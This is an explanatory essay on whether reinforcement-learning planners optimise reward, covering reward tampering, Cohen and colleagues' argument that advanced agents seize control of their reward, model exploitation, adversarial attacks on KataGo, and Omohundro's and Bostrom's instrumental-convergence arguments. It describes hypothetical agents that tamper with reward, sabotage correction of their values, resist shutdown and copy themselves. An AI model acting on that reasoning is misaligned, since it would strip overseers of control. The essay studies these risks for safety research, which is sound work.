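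In 2023 Turner added a note that limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient training. He accepts that AIXI would maximise reward, because it plans explicitly for reward. Planning agents with trained networks lie somewhere between these cases, and people argued about them in the comments on Turner's later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*.

The writer Gwern Branwen accused Turner of treating AlphaZero as an exception that could be ignored. Turner replied that it is no exception. Its search mostly evaluates positions with a trained network, so on his view the whole system doesn't directly optimise the reward signal. It might be optimising something that correlated with reward in training, which could be winning or something stranger. He would agree that reward was the target if most of the optimisation came from searching on the reward itself.

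Branwen answers that Monte Carlo tree search converges on the best move as the number of simulations grows. Once the tree contains every continuation to the end of the game, the true results have replaced all the network's estimates. On this view the network is only a cache of approximate answers that saves the search from recomputing them. He also notes that such programs give up pieces or territory when ahead to make victory more certain, and take large risks when behind, which a program that had merely learned to value capturing pieces wouldn't do.

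Millidge takes a position between them. He agrees that model-free methods teach agents heuristics that happen to earn reward, without any reasoning about reward. But he thinks tree search does maximise reward directly. AlphaGo-style agents combine the two. He expects advanced AI to develop in this direction and thinks most of the danger lies there. Turner replied that direct optimisation hadn't worked at scale in the past.

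### Unlimited search and 800 simulations

Branwen's convergence claim is true of AlphaZero only when the program has the exact rules and the search goes on indefinitely. Under the selection formula, the search then eventually retries any move with a prior above zero.

In training, AlphaZero stops searching after 800 simulations. Suppose it must choose between two plans in a middlegame. One leads to a blocked position that the network values at 0.7, although perfect play would end in a draw. The other leads to a won endgame that the network values at only 0.5. If the search reaches no finished game in either plan, and the network values the deeper positions in each plan about the same as that plan's first position, AlphaZero picks the blocked position. With unlimited search it would pick the endgame. Turner and Branwen could agree on all of this and still disagree about what AlphaZero "optimises",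 because Branwen is describing what the procedure converges to with unlimited search and Turner is describing the program that runs.

The actual budget matters more for predicting behaviour. AlphaZero's choice follows the true reward function in the stalemate position and the value function in the blocked position. This also shows a weakness in Turner's test, which measures how much of the optimisation comes from search, because an agent can search a great deal and still compare only learned estimates. For example, longer searches greatly improve MuZero's play in Go, even though the search never uses the rules that determine who has won.

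MuZero therefore falls outside Branwen's claim as he states it. With unlimited simulations, its search would converge on the best plan according to its learned model and predictions. This might not be the best plan in the real game.

Branwen's second argument is that the network's errors don't last, because its value estimates come from reward and training eventually corrects them. That requires training to continue and to visit the positions where the estimates are wrong. Self-play at chess meets these conditions quite well, but training an agent in the wider world would meet them less well, since the agent can't try every action, some actions can't be undone, and the world changes while it learns.

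AlphaZero's play can't show whether it pursues reward or victory, because no legal chess move earns the reward for a win without winning the game. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser requires a choice between the two, which AlphaZero never faces.

### Learning to follow the reward

Branwen also disputes Turner's thesis for model-free training. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and the better lever occasionally becomes the worse one. A simple network with no input and no memory learns to favour the lever that gave more reward in training. After a swap, it keeps pulling that lever until further training slowly changes its weights. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input can learn a policy that switches levers after a few unrewarded pulls, without any further change to its weights.

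The number of failures the agent should tolerate depends on the odds. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the agent starts with a 1% suspicion that the levers have been swapped. A failure is four times as likely after a swap as before it. Three failures in a row raise the odds of a swap from 1:99 to 64:99, and a fourth raises them to 256:99, so the agent should switch after the fourth. A network trained by REINFORCE can learn to act as though it made this calculation, even though the training method contains no model of the levers.

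The example shows that model-free training can produce an agent that tracks reward and adjusts to it, much as the Sokoban agents learned to plan without a built-in planner. We can't tell from its choices whether it seeks the payment or the signal that records the payment, because the two always occur together. To distinguish them, we would need an agent that can affect the signal in some way other than by doing the task.

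Another objection in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* is that Turner's argument about REINFORCE doesn't show that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was wrong about the programs he described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Those programs gradually build up an evaluation function for states or actions, so they estimate future reward explicitly, as MuZero does.

### A planner with desires that reward edits

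The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a model-based agent whose planner pursues its value function. He divides the agent into two interacting parts. The first plans, using a world model and the value function, which is a learned estimate of how desirable different outcomes are. The second compares these estimates with the rewards that arrive and adjusts them when they differ. Together the two parts form a system built to raise reward, but the planner pursues whatever the value function currently favours.

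In its simplest form the adjustment is

$$\hat{v} \leftarrow \hat{v} + \alpha\,(r - \hat{v})$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the learned estimate for an outcome, $r$ is the reward received and $\alpha$ sets how fast the estimate changes. Suppose the corridor robot has learned that docking brings 10, and the designers then change the reward function so that docking brings nothing. The robot starts in cell 3 and plans two steps ahead, with a discount factor of 0.9 and $\alpha$ at 0.5. The dock looks worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the solar panel 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it goes to the dock and receives 0. Its estimate falls to 5, which still makes the dock look worth 4.5. After a second visit the dock looks worth 2.25, and the robot goes a third time. Only then does the estimate fall to 1.25, and the robot turns to the panel. On three trips it planned competently for something that earned no reward.

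Byrnes concludes that such an agent is "trying to do something", but generally not trying to maximise its reward signal. What he calls the agent's desires are for things in its world model, such as docks or food. When a reward exceeds the estimate, the adjustment raises the value of whatever parts of the model were active at the time, regardless of what they represent. If one of those parts represents the reward signal itself, it may gain some value too. Byrnes therefore expects that an agent could acquire a weak drive towards its own reward alongside other desires, and he thinks most people have something similar.

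An agent of this kind may also learn that its desires are being edited. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if his own taste in ice cream changed, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. A planner that valued its present goals in this way would have a reason to sabotage the process that adjusts them. Byrnes thinks it could also come to value the adjustment, and so accept correction, but he doesn't expect this by default.

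How far the learned estimates depart from reward is an empirical question. A value function can differ from reward in principle and still be accurate almost everywhere the agent goes, and planning may help correct it by finding rewards that the old estimates missed. Byrnes's point is strongest where rewards are rare or the plans are new. For example, no existing reward function can score an idea for a new kind of microscope before anyone has built one, so the agent has to use its trained components to evaluate the idea.

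### Why an open world requires a learned utility function

Millidge reaches a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. He considers the two obvious inputs for a hand-written utility function for maximising paperclips in the real world and finds that neither works.

The utility function could take the agent's observations and count the paperclips in view. If the agent sees 50 paperclips, its utility is 50, and if it turns away to fetch more wire, its utility drops to 0. It would therefore do best to keep looking at the paperclips it already has. Adding a camera, or switching one off for repairs, could also change the count without changing the number of paperclips.

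The alternative is a function of the agent's internal estimate of the world, which can include paperclips out of sight. But a learning agent keeps revising how it represents the world, so a function written for an old representation may use the wrong numbers. The programmers would also have to understand in advance how the agent will represent the world, even once it is far more capable than they are. Millidge admits he can't prove that writing such a function by hand is impossible, but he concludes that developers will have to train it instead.

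A learned utility function can change, unlike that of the wrapper mind. Developers could correct it after deployment by adding training examples, and further experience could make it drift. The planner may also find futures that the function scores wrongly. If developers freeze the network after training, however, the planner again has a fixed utility function, with whatever errors it contained at the time.

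### Judging plans by the current reward function

*Reward tampering* means obtaining reward by interfering with the process that produces it. It is also called *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) examine when an agent would have tampering as an instrumental goal, meaning that it can tamper and that doing so would increase the reward it observes. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs.

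Their main example is a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program that computes the reward starts with the wrong settings and rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also step on two tiles that flip the settings for rocks and diamonds between +1 and −1.

A standard agent maximises the rewards it will actually receive, including those computed after the settings have changed. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with an agent that judges all future states by the reward function in place now. The two quantities are

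$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

Here $k$ is the present step, $S_t$ is the state at a later step $t$, and $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings at that step. In the second sum the settings stay at $\Theta_k$. An agent that maximises this sum gains nothing directly from changing the settings, because it scores the results with its present function.

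The settings can still matter indirectly, because they affect how the agent will act later. This gives the agent a reason to protect its present function from correction, unless it ignores this effect and plans as though that function will govern all its future actions. Everitt and colleagues also describe two designs that learn the intended goal from the user.

| Agent | What it does in the example |
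|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and anticipates that later changes will affect its behaviour | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores the effect of later changes | Does not avoid the user or flip the settings, and collects diamonds once corrected |
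| Treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended goal | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Uses the function the user would have set had the agent followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that this function rewards diamonds, and collects them |

These results assume that the reward function scores states of the world rather than its own settings, and that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the settings, for instance, an agent might change them to convince those people that it would cooperate. The analysis also doesn't show that the reward function is a good one, and an agent with no interest in tampering will still pursue a badly chosen goal.

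### Tampering with inputs, and what current planners would do

A reward function can be intact and still receive false information. For example, Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that discovers a fault in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. Using the current reward function doesn't help, because it would also reward the car for the false location.

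One remedy, first proposed by Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A car that knows about the fault believes it is still far from its destination, even when its receiver indicates otherwise. But the reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly. A simple example from Everitt and colleagues illustrates Millidge's worry about shifting representations. One predictive model represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the second model replaced the first, an unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour.

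These distinctions separate agents that otherwise look alike. AlphaZero's search scores finished positions in its imagined games with its own copy of the rules, so falsifying the scoreboard would not change those scores, even if a move could do it. PETS plans whole sequences of actions by applying the designers' reward function to predicted observations. The analysis by Everitt and colleagues implies that it would have no reason to edit that function or to prevent others from editing it. It might still hold a picture of a completed task in front of its camera.

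MuZero learns to predict the reward it receives. Suppose a similar agent controlled a robot and once, by accident, altered the wiring that delivers its reward, which raised the reward. The predictor would learn from the training data that this action yields a high reward, and the planner could then choose it deliberately. Without such an accident, the predicted reward for tampering would depend on how the network generalised. So replacing a given reward function with a trained predictor of incoming reward can create an incentive to tamper that the planner didn't have before.

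### Why an advanced planner might intervene in its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a more pessimistic argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Their agent has to infer its goal from what it observes, including rewards, while making long-term plans in an unknown environment. Suppose an operator watches a robot tidy a room and types in a score, which travels along a cable to the robot's memory. The robot could hypothesise that reward depends on how tidy the room is, or that it depends on the number that reaches its memory. Both hypotheses fit every score the robot has received, as long as nobody has interfered with the cable.

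The argument rests on six assumptions, which can be paraphrased as follows:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, so it will consider the number in memory as a possible goal.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. Its way of learning doesn't strongly favour the room over the number from the start.
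4. Testing between the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
5. With a rich enough range of actions, an agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent experiments. It might interrupt the cable once, while the room is untidy, and send itself a high score. Receiving that score would support the hypothesis about the number. As Cohen and colleagues put it, the agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

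With the last two assumptions, this conclusion implies a danger to people. People would try to stop the agent, so it would have a reason to prevent them. Even a small risk of losing control would be worth reducing. If the agent expected a reward of 1 at each of a million steps, raising its chance of keeping control from 99% to 99.9% would add 9,000 to its expected total. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the outcome as a competition for resources such as energy, in which the agent leaves people without enough to grow food. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigns a probability to each assumption and argues that the chance of such a catastrophe exceeds 35%.

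### Objections to the six assumptions

The fifth assumption clearly fails for present game-playing agents such as AlphaZero, which can only make legal moves. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the assumption doesn't hold for a system with only a few restricted actions, but that an advanced system with internet access could have many more. The second assumption describes AIXI better than it describes MuZero, which explores partly through random noise and doesn't plan experiments to find out what its reward depends on.

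Turner's and Byrnes's arguments bear mainly on the third assumption. An agent that compares explicit hypotheses about its goal may well treat the room and the number equally. A trained planner has a value function instead of hypotheses, and training may have attached value to tidy rooms long before the planner could represent cables and memory. It could know that cutting the cable would produce a high number and still prefer the tidy room. It would also have a reason to avoid tampering if it foresaw that rewarding itself for an untidy room would change what it valued.

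But that doesn't make the agent safe. An agent that wants to keep its present values has a reason to control the reward process so that nobody can use it to change them. Everitt and colleagues' second agent does this when it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. People would lose control of the reward process in either case, though the agent would have a different goal.

A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* raises another objection to Turner. Developers design reinforcement learning algorithms to maximise reward, and theorists analyse what happens when the algorithms succeed. If a design is dangerous even when it succeeds, one shouldn't expect imperfect learning to make it safe while leaving it highly capable. The commenter compares relying on imperfect learning to hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because of errors in the equations rather than despite them.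 This is a fair reply to anyone who treats imperfect learning as a safeguard, but it doesn't establish the more specific prediction that an imperfect learner would tamper.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and raise concerns about each. A designer could limit how far ahead the agent plans, train it to imitate people, or make it averse to risk. In *quantilization*, the agent chooses at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it infers the goal from how people behave.

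The design in which the agent treats corrections as evidence can also avoid tampering, but only if the designers supply additional information. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from its own data how the user's corrections relate to that reward. The designers have to specify the relation correctly, even for corrections that the agent has influenced. This agrees with Cohen and colleagues' claim that the agent can't learn from any observation whether a high score stands for a tidy room or is itself the goal. Whether a capable planner tampers would then depend on what its designers and its training had built in before it faced the choice.

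## What search does to errors in the world model and the value function

A planner that picks the plan with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high, even if its scores are right on average. Suppose two plans are both worth 0, and each score is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. A quarter of the time, both scores are −1. Otherwise at least one is +1, and the planner picks a plan that scored +1. The chosen plan's score is therefore 0.5 too high on average.

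The more plans a planner compares, the more the highest score tends to overstate the true worth of the plan it belongs to. Suppose all plans have the same true worth, and each score is that worth plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score is too high by about 1.5σ with 10 plans, 2.5σ with 100 and 3.2σ with 1,000. If σ is 10 points, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans will on average score about 32 points above its true worth. Decision theorists call this effect the *optimiser's curse*.

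The curse doesn't make the choice worse in this example, because all the plans are equally good. If the plans' true values instead varied as much as the errors, about half of the best-scoring plan's lead over the average plan would be real and the rest would be error. The best-scoring plan of 10 would then be truly better than average by about 1.1σ, and the best-scoring plan of 1,000 by about 2.3σ. Searching more plans would therefore find better ones, even though their scores would overestimate their value by more.

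Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is worthless but, because of a flaw in the model, scores higher than any good plan. A search through 10 random plans has a 1% chance of including such a plan. The chance rises to about 10% for 100 plans, 63% for 1,000, and almost 100% for 10,000. More search therefore improves the planner's choices at first, then makes them worse.

### Exploiting a learned world model

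Researchers call it *model exploitation* when a planner or policy scores well in a learned world model by taking advantage of the model's errors. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) compared planning with learned models to planning with the true simulator on five simulated control tasks. The learned models did almost as well on four of them, though in one, where the agent has to swing a ball into a cup, some plans had the ball pass through the top of the cup. On the fifth task, controlling a humanoid body, planning failed with every learned model. The planner found actions that made the imagined humanoid float in mid-air.

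Lutter and colleagues also found that a model's average prediction error was a poor guide to how well an agent could plan with it. When they trained models to predict further ahead, the error on recorded behaviour kept falling, but beyond a certain point the planner earned less reward. Recorded behaviour covers only some of the situations a planner can simulate.

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) calls planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In its example, a network learned from recordings of a conventional controller to predict how a chemical reactor with three valves would behave. The planner then proposed abrupt valve movements, and the network's predictions for them were far from what the reactor would have done.

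*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) has the clearest measurements. It studies planners that, like V-JEPA 2-AC, search for actions leading to a goal image. In one task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, with 300 candidate action sequences in each of 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round to see whether it worked.

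The plan reached the goal in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted distance from the goal kept falling throughout, so the decline could not be detected from the agent's own estimate. In 122 of the problems the plan worked after at least one of the rounds, but in 64 of these the final plan failed.

The released training data for this task had an unusual defect, position labels that disagreed with the images, and the failing plans exploited it. A model retrained on corrected labels reached the goal in 82% of problems. But Tian and colleagues found the same effect elsewhere. In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. On a cube-moving task with LeWorldModel, success fell only from 68% to 64%.

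Tian and colleagues could not find a reliable way to recognise the bad plans from the model's predictions. They tested how well the predicted distance from the goal separated failing plans from successful ones, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The predicted distance scored 0.51 in the two-room task and 0.55 in the cube task. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped in the two-room task but not in the cube task, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

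### KataGo and errors in the value function

A perfect world model doesn't remove the problem if the planner relies on a trained value function. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, is built much like AlphaZero and searches with the exact rules of the game. It plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo.

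The attacker could run a copy of KataGo's network but couldn't read or change its weights. It played against a frozen KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its first successful strategy made KataGo pass too early and lose on a technicality. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely, so Wang and colleagues repeated the training against a version of KataGo with that rule.

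In the new strategy, the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring by occupying every empty point next to it. In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker isn't a strong Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
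|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% |
| 1 million simulations | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and ten million take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Search helps here, unlike in the two-room task, because KataGo simulates moves using the real rules. A deep enough simulation reaches the capture, and the resulting position is easier for the value function to evaluate. But the ring takes many moves to complete and capture, and the search relies on the faulty estimates until it gets near that point.

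One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Other strong programs have the same weakness.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when it used 100,000.

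Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the new training. A new version of the ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network running 65,536 simulations per move. They also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network, which would give away two stones for no benefit. An attacker that exploited this won 91% of games when the network ran 512 simulations per move, but it did worse against longer searches.

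Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. This made KataGo harder to attack but did not remove the weakness. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations but only 4% when it used 4,096.

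KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble recognising a large ring. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly. It still lost 78% of games to a version of the ring attack at 65,536 simulations. They suspect the weakness comes from self-play training, in which a program never meets an opponent that works differently from itself.

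KataGo's errors remained hidden until an opponent searched for them, whereas in the two-room task the agent's own planner did the searching.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to imagine only a few steps at a time. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, began with a guarantee for a policy $\pi$ trained inside a learned model:

$$\eta[\pi] \;\ge\; \hat{\eta}[\pi] - \left[ \frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4\, r_{\max}\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} \right]$$

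Here $\eta$ is the policy's true return, $\hat{\eta}$ is its return in the model, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. The model's error $\epsilon_m$ is the share of probability it assigns to the wrong next states and rewards, and $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, $r_{\max}$ is 1, the model misplaces 1% of the probability and the policy hasn't moved, the bracket comes to 198, but no policy can earn more than 100 in total. So the bound guarantees nothing useful even for a fairly good model, because small errors may build up over a long imagined future.

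Janner and colleagues' method, model-based policy optimization, starts many short imagined sequences from states the agent has actually visited and, like Dreamer, trains a policy on them. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as a standard model-free method did after 3 million. With several models and short sequences, they found little sign that the policy exploited the models' errors, and the models tended to underestimate the real returns. In a hopping task, single-step sequences kept much of the benefit, while 200-step sequences did worse and 500-step sequences were too inaccurate to use.

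Shorter sequences rely more on the value function, which has errors of its own. A fixed length is also crude, because the same model may be accurate for 50 steps from one state and only two from another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) proposes continuing each sequence only while it stays in a region where the model is accurate enough.

A planner can also penalise uncertainty. Developers train several models on the same data from different random starting weights, and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the training data contain little information about a situation. Suppose five models all predict a return of 10 for a familiar plan. For an unusual plan they predict 30, 25, 10, 3 and 2. The unusual plan has the higher average, 14, but its standard deviation is about 11.5. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation from each average, it chooses the familiar plan,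 which scores 10, over the unusual one, which scores about 2.5.

PETS only averages its models' predictions, which already stops a single optimistic model from determining the choice. MOPO and MOReL, two methods for learning from recorded data, subtract a penalty. Lutter and colleagues found that using several models doubled the reward in the ball-and-cup task when the models made a single prediction for each step, and raised it by up to 20% in the other tasks, but planning still failed on the humanoid. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of models, and a strong penalty also rejects unfamiliar plans that would have worked. Models trained on the same data may also agree on the same wrong answer, in which case the penalty is small even though the prediction is wrong.

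Another approach is to keep plans close to behaviour that is known to work. The reactor study uses a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise added to recorded trajectories. The planner can use it to measure how far a plan departs from the recordings. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from its imitation of human players has a similar effect. The drawback is that the agent rarely finds strategies that were missing from the behaviour it learned from.

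Quantilization limits the departure in a different way. Suppose a quantilizer draws 1,000 plans from a trusted policy and picks one of the 10 best-scoring plans at random. If one in 1,000 of the policy's plans exploits the flaw described earlier, the quantilizer picks such a plan about 10% of the time, compared with 63% for a planner that always takes the top-scoring plan. The quantilizer gives up some of the benefit of the best genuine plans, and its safety depends on the trusted policy.

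Developers can instead repair the model where the planner goes wrong. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) corrects the trajectories the planner proposes and trains the world model further on the corrected versions. This requires finding out what the proposed actions would really do, which may be expensive or dangerous outside a simulator.

Tian and colleagues leave the model unchanged and check whether each plan's actions match the changes in state that the model predicts. For example, a plan might move the corridor robot one cell to the right while the model predicts that it will go from cell 2 to cell 5. A small network learns to infer the combined effect of five actions from the states before and after them, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred effect. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76%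 and added at most about 3% to the planning time. The check can't detect a wrong prediction that is consistent with the plan's actions.

*RiskZero*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses a different danger, which is that MuZero may accept a small chance of disaster because it maximises the average return. Suppose one plan returns 10 95% of the time and −100 otherwise, while another always returns 4. The risky plan has the higher average, 4.5. RiskZero learns a distribution of possible returns instead of a single average, and its search can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. If it scored each plan by the average of its worst 10% of outcomes, the risky plan would score −45 and the safe plan 4.

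RiskZero did better than earlier risk-sensitive methods in all its tests, though it assumes that each action has a fixed effect on the state. It protects only against disasters that the model predicts. If the model has never learned that an action can lead to disaster, the planner may well choose that action because its worst predicted outcomes look good.

### Turner's objection

In 2022 Turner argued that the optimiser's curse is a reason to avoid AI designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only aim is a high score. Suppose the goal is to make diamonds and the grader predicts how many each plan will produce. In his view, the actor then pursues high predictions, so it prefers a plan that exploits the grader's errors to one that makes diamonds. He doubts that anyone can build a grader without exploitable errors, even for a goal as simple as planting flowers.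 The argument doesn't depend on reward tampering, since it also applies when the grader is a formula that the agent can't alter.

Turner compares two children. One wants only to do what his model of his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour. The other wants to work hard and behave well. At first they act alike. As the first child becomes cleverer, he notices that her ratings rise when he spends time near a gym teacher she likes. Later he finds that some meaningless scribbles and a tilt of the head make his model of her return a rating of 10 million. The second child has no reason to look for such tricks, because they don't involve hard work.

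Turner doesn't object to all planning. Somebody who compares three research projects and picks the most promising also scores them, but with three sensible options the errors in those scores will probably be small. He favours an agent whose values influence which plans it thinks of, so that it never searches all possible plans for the highest score.

PlaNet is close to the design Turner criticises, because its planner looks only for the highest predicted reward. MuZero's policy network guides its search, and Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero played worse without this guidance, as one would expect from Turner's argument.

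A commenter replied that Turner's alternative moves the difficulty to training. If the trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for making the pictures, the agent may come to value pictures. It will then pursue them without needing to fool any grader. The commenter also thinks a grader needn't be perfect, as long as the agent can't find the errors that remain.

### Failed plans and wrong goals

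Millidge agrees that a planner acts as an adversary to its own learned components, but he expects a less dangerous result. If the planner finds plans that score highly only because of noise in the reward model, he thinks the agent will act incoherently rather than pursue some alien goal efficiently. Searching harder than the reward model can support would then make the agent less capable.

The experiments with learned world models support Turner's claim that the search finds errors which the agent can't recognise. In the failures that Tian and colleagues show, the agent ends up on the wrong side of a wall or drops the cube far from its target. These plans fail because the world doesn't behave as the model predicted, and more search makes the agent worse at its task. But how often the search finds such errors varies greatly, and six of the 13 planners rarely lost a good plan.

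KataGo fits Millidge's account less well. It makes systematic errors, repeatedly misjudging the same kind of position, but remains superhuman in ordinary games. An exploitable error in one area therefore needn't make an agent incompetent elsewhere. Still, KataGo's mistakes make it lose rather than effectively pursue another goal.

The dispute depends on a case that neither set of experiments covers, in which the world model is accurate but the component that scores outcomes makes a systematic error. An agent that correctly predicts how to make pictures of diamonds, but consistently scores them as real diamonds, could produce pictures very competently, and its plans would work exactly as predicted. Reward hacking, in which a language model earns a high score without doing the intended task, is closer to this case than anything in the planning experiments.

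Researchers could test this disagreement by giving a planner a perfect simulator and a trained reward predictor with a known flaw, then lengthening the search. Erratic behaviour would support Millidge. If the agent instead reached the same overrated outcome from many starting points, and did so more reliably with more search, Turner's concern would be justified.

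## The classic arguments, premise by premise, applied to planning agents

A planner that competently pursues the wrong goal may not harm anyone. For example, a program that tried to lose at chess would be useless but harmless. But according to the classic arguments for AI risk, a harmless goal does little to make a capable agent safe, because almost any goal gives such an agent reasons to avoid shutdown, preserve its goal and gain resources. One of the earliest versions of the argument is about a chess player.

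### The chess robot and Bostrom's two theses

Omohundro (2008) argues that even a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives a one-step argument for the claim about shutdown: a robot that is turned off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the robot needs computing power, as well as money for chess books and tutors, and that having copies of itself in different places would make the loss of any one of them less serious.

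Omohundro's *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them. Nick Bostrom thinks the word suggests an inner urge, which the argument doesn't need. For example, people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, without having a drive to do it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divides the argument into two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, one the agent pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent planner could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated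 goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. The thesis is also compatible with objective moral truths, because an agent could plan very well and still be unable to grasp those truths or be moved by them.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, so it doesn't require that anyone can swap the goal inside a particular agent. Developers can't easily give a trained MuZero a new goal, but they could train another MuZero from scratch on a version of chess in which checkmate loses. The second agent could be about as good at its game as the first is at ordinary chess. So the thesis can hold even for agents whose goal and optimiser are mixed together.

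The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one, because an agent that still exists later can usually do more for its goal. Another is preserving the goal. If somebody changed a chess robot so that it also cared about draughts, it would later put less effort into chess, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom thinks that for software, which can copy itself and move between machines, keeping the goal may matter more than keeping any particular copy.

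He also describes cases in which an agent would change its own final goals. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. Others might reward it for having different goals, or it might already want to become a more compassionate kind of agent. It might also delete part of its utility function if storing that part used more resources than it was ever likely to be worth.

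Bostrom developed both theses in *Superintelligence*. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book, notes that he seems to assume programmers could give a superintelligent AI stable, overwhelming final goals, and that he relies on this assumption when he answers objections to orthogonality. Assuming that an AI has overwhelming goals is much stronger than assuming that it has goals of some kind.

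### Six premises

A chess robot that fights for its survival needs more than a goal and a planner. The classic arguments rely on six premises, some of which they leave unstated:

1. The agent has a stable goal that ranks outcomes, and extra time or resources would let it achieve more.
2. It chooses actions by predicting their consequences.
3. Its world model includes the agent itself, the people who oversee it and its off switch.
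4. It gives weight to results far in the future.
5. It has effective ways to gain power, and its planner considers them.
6. No rule or competing value overrides the goal.

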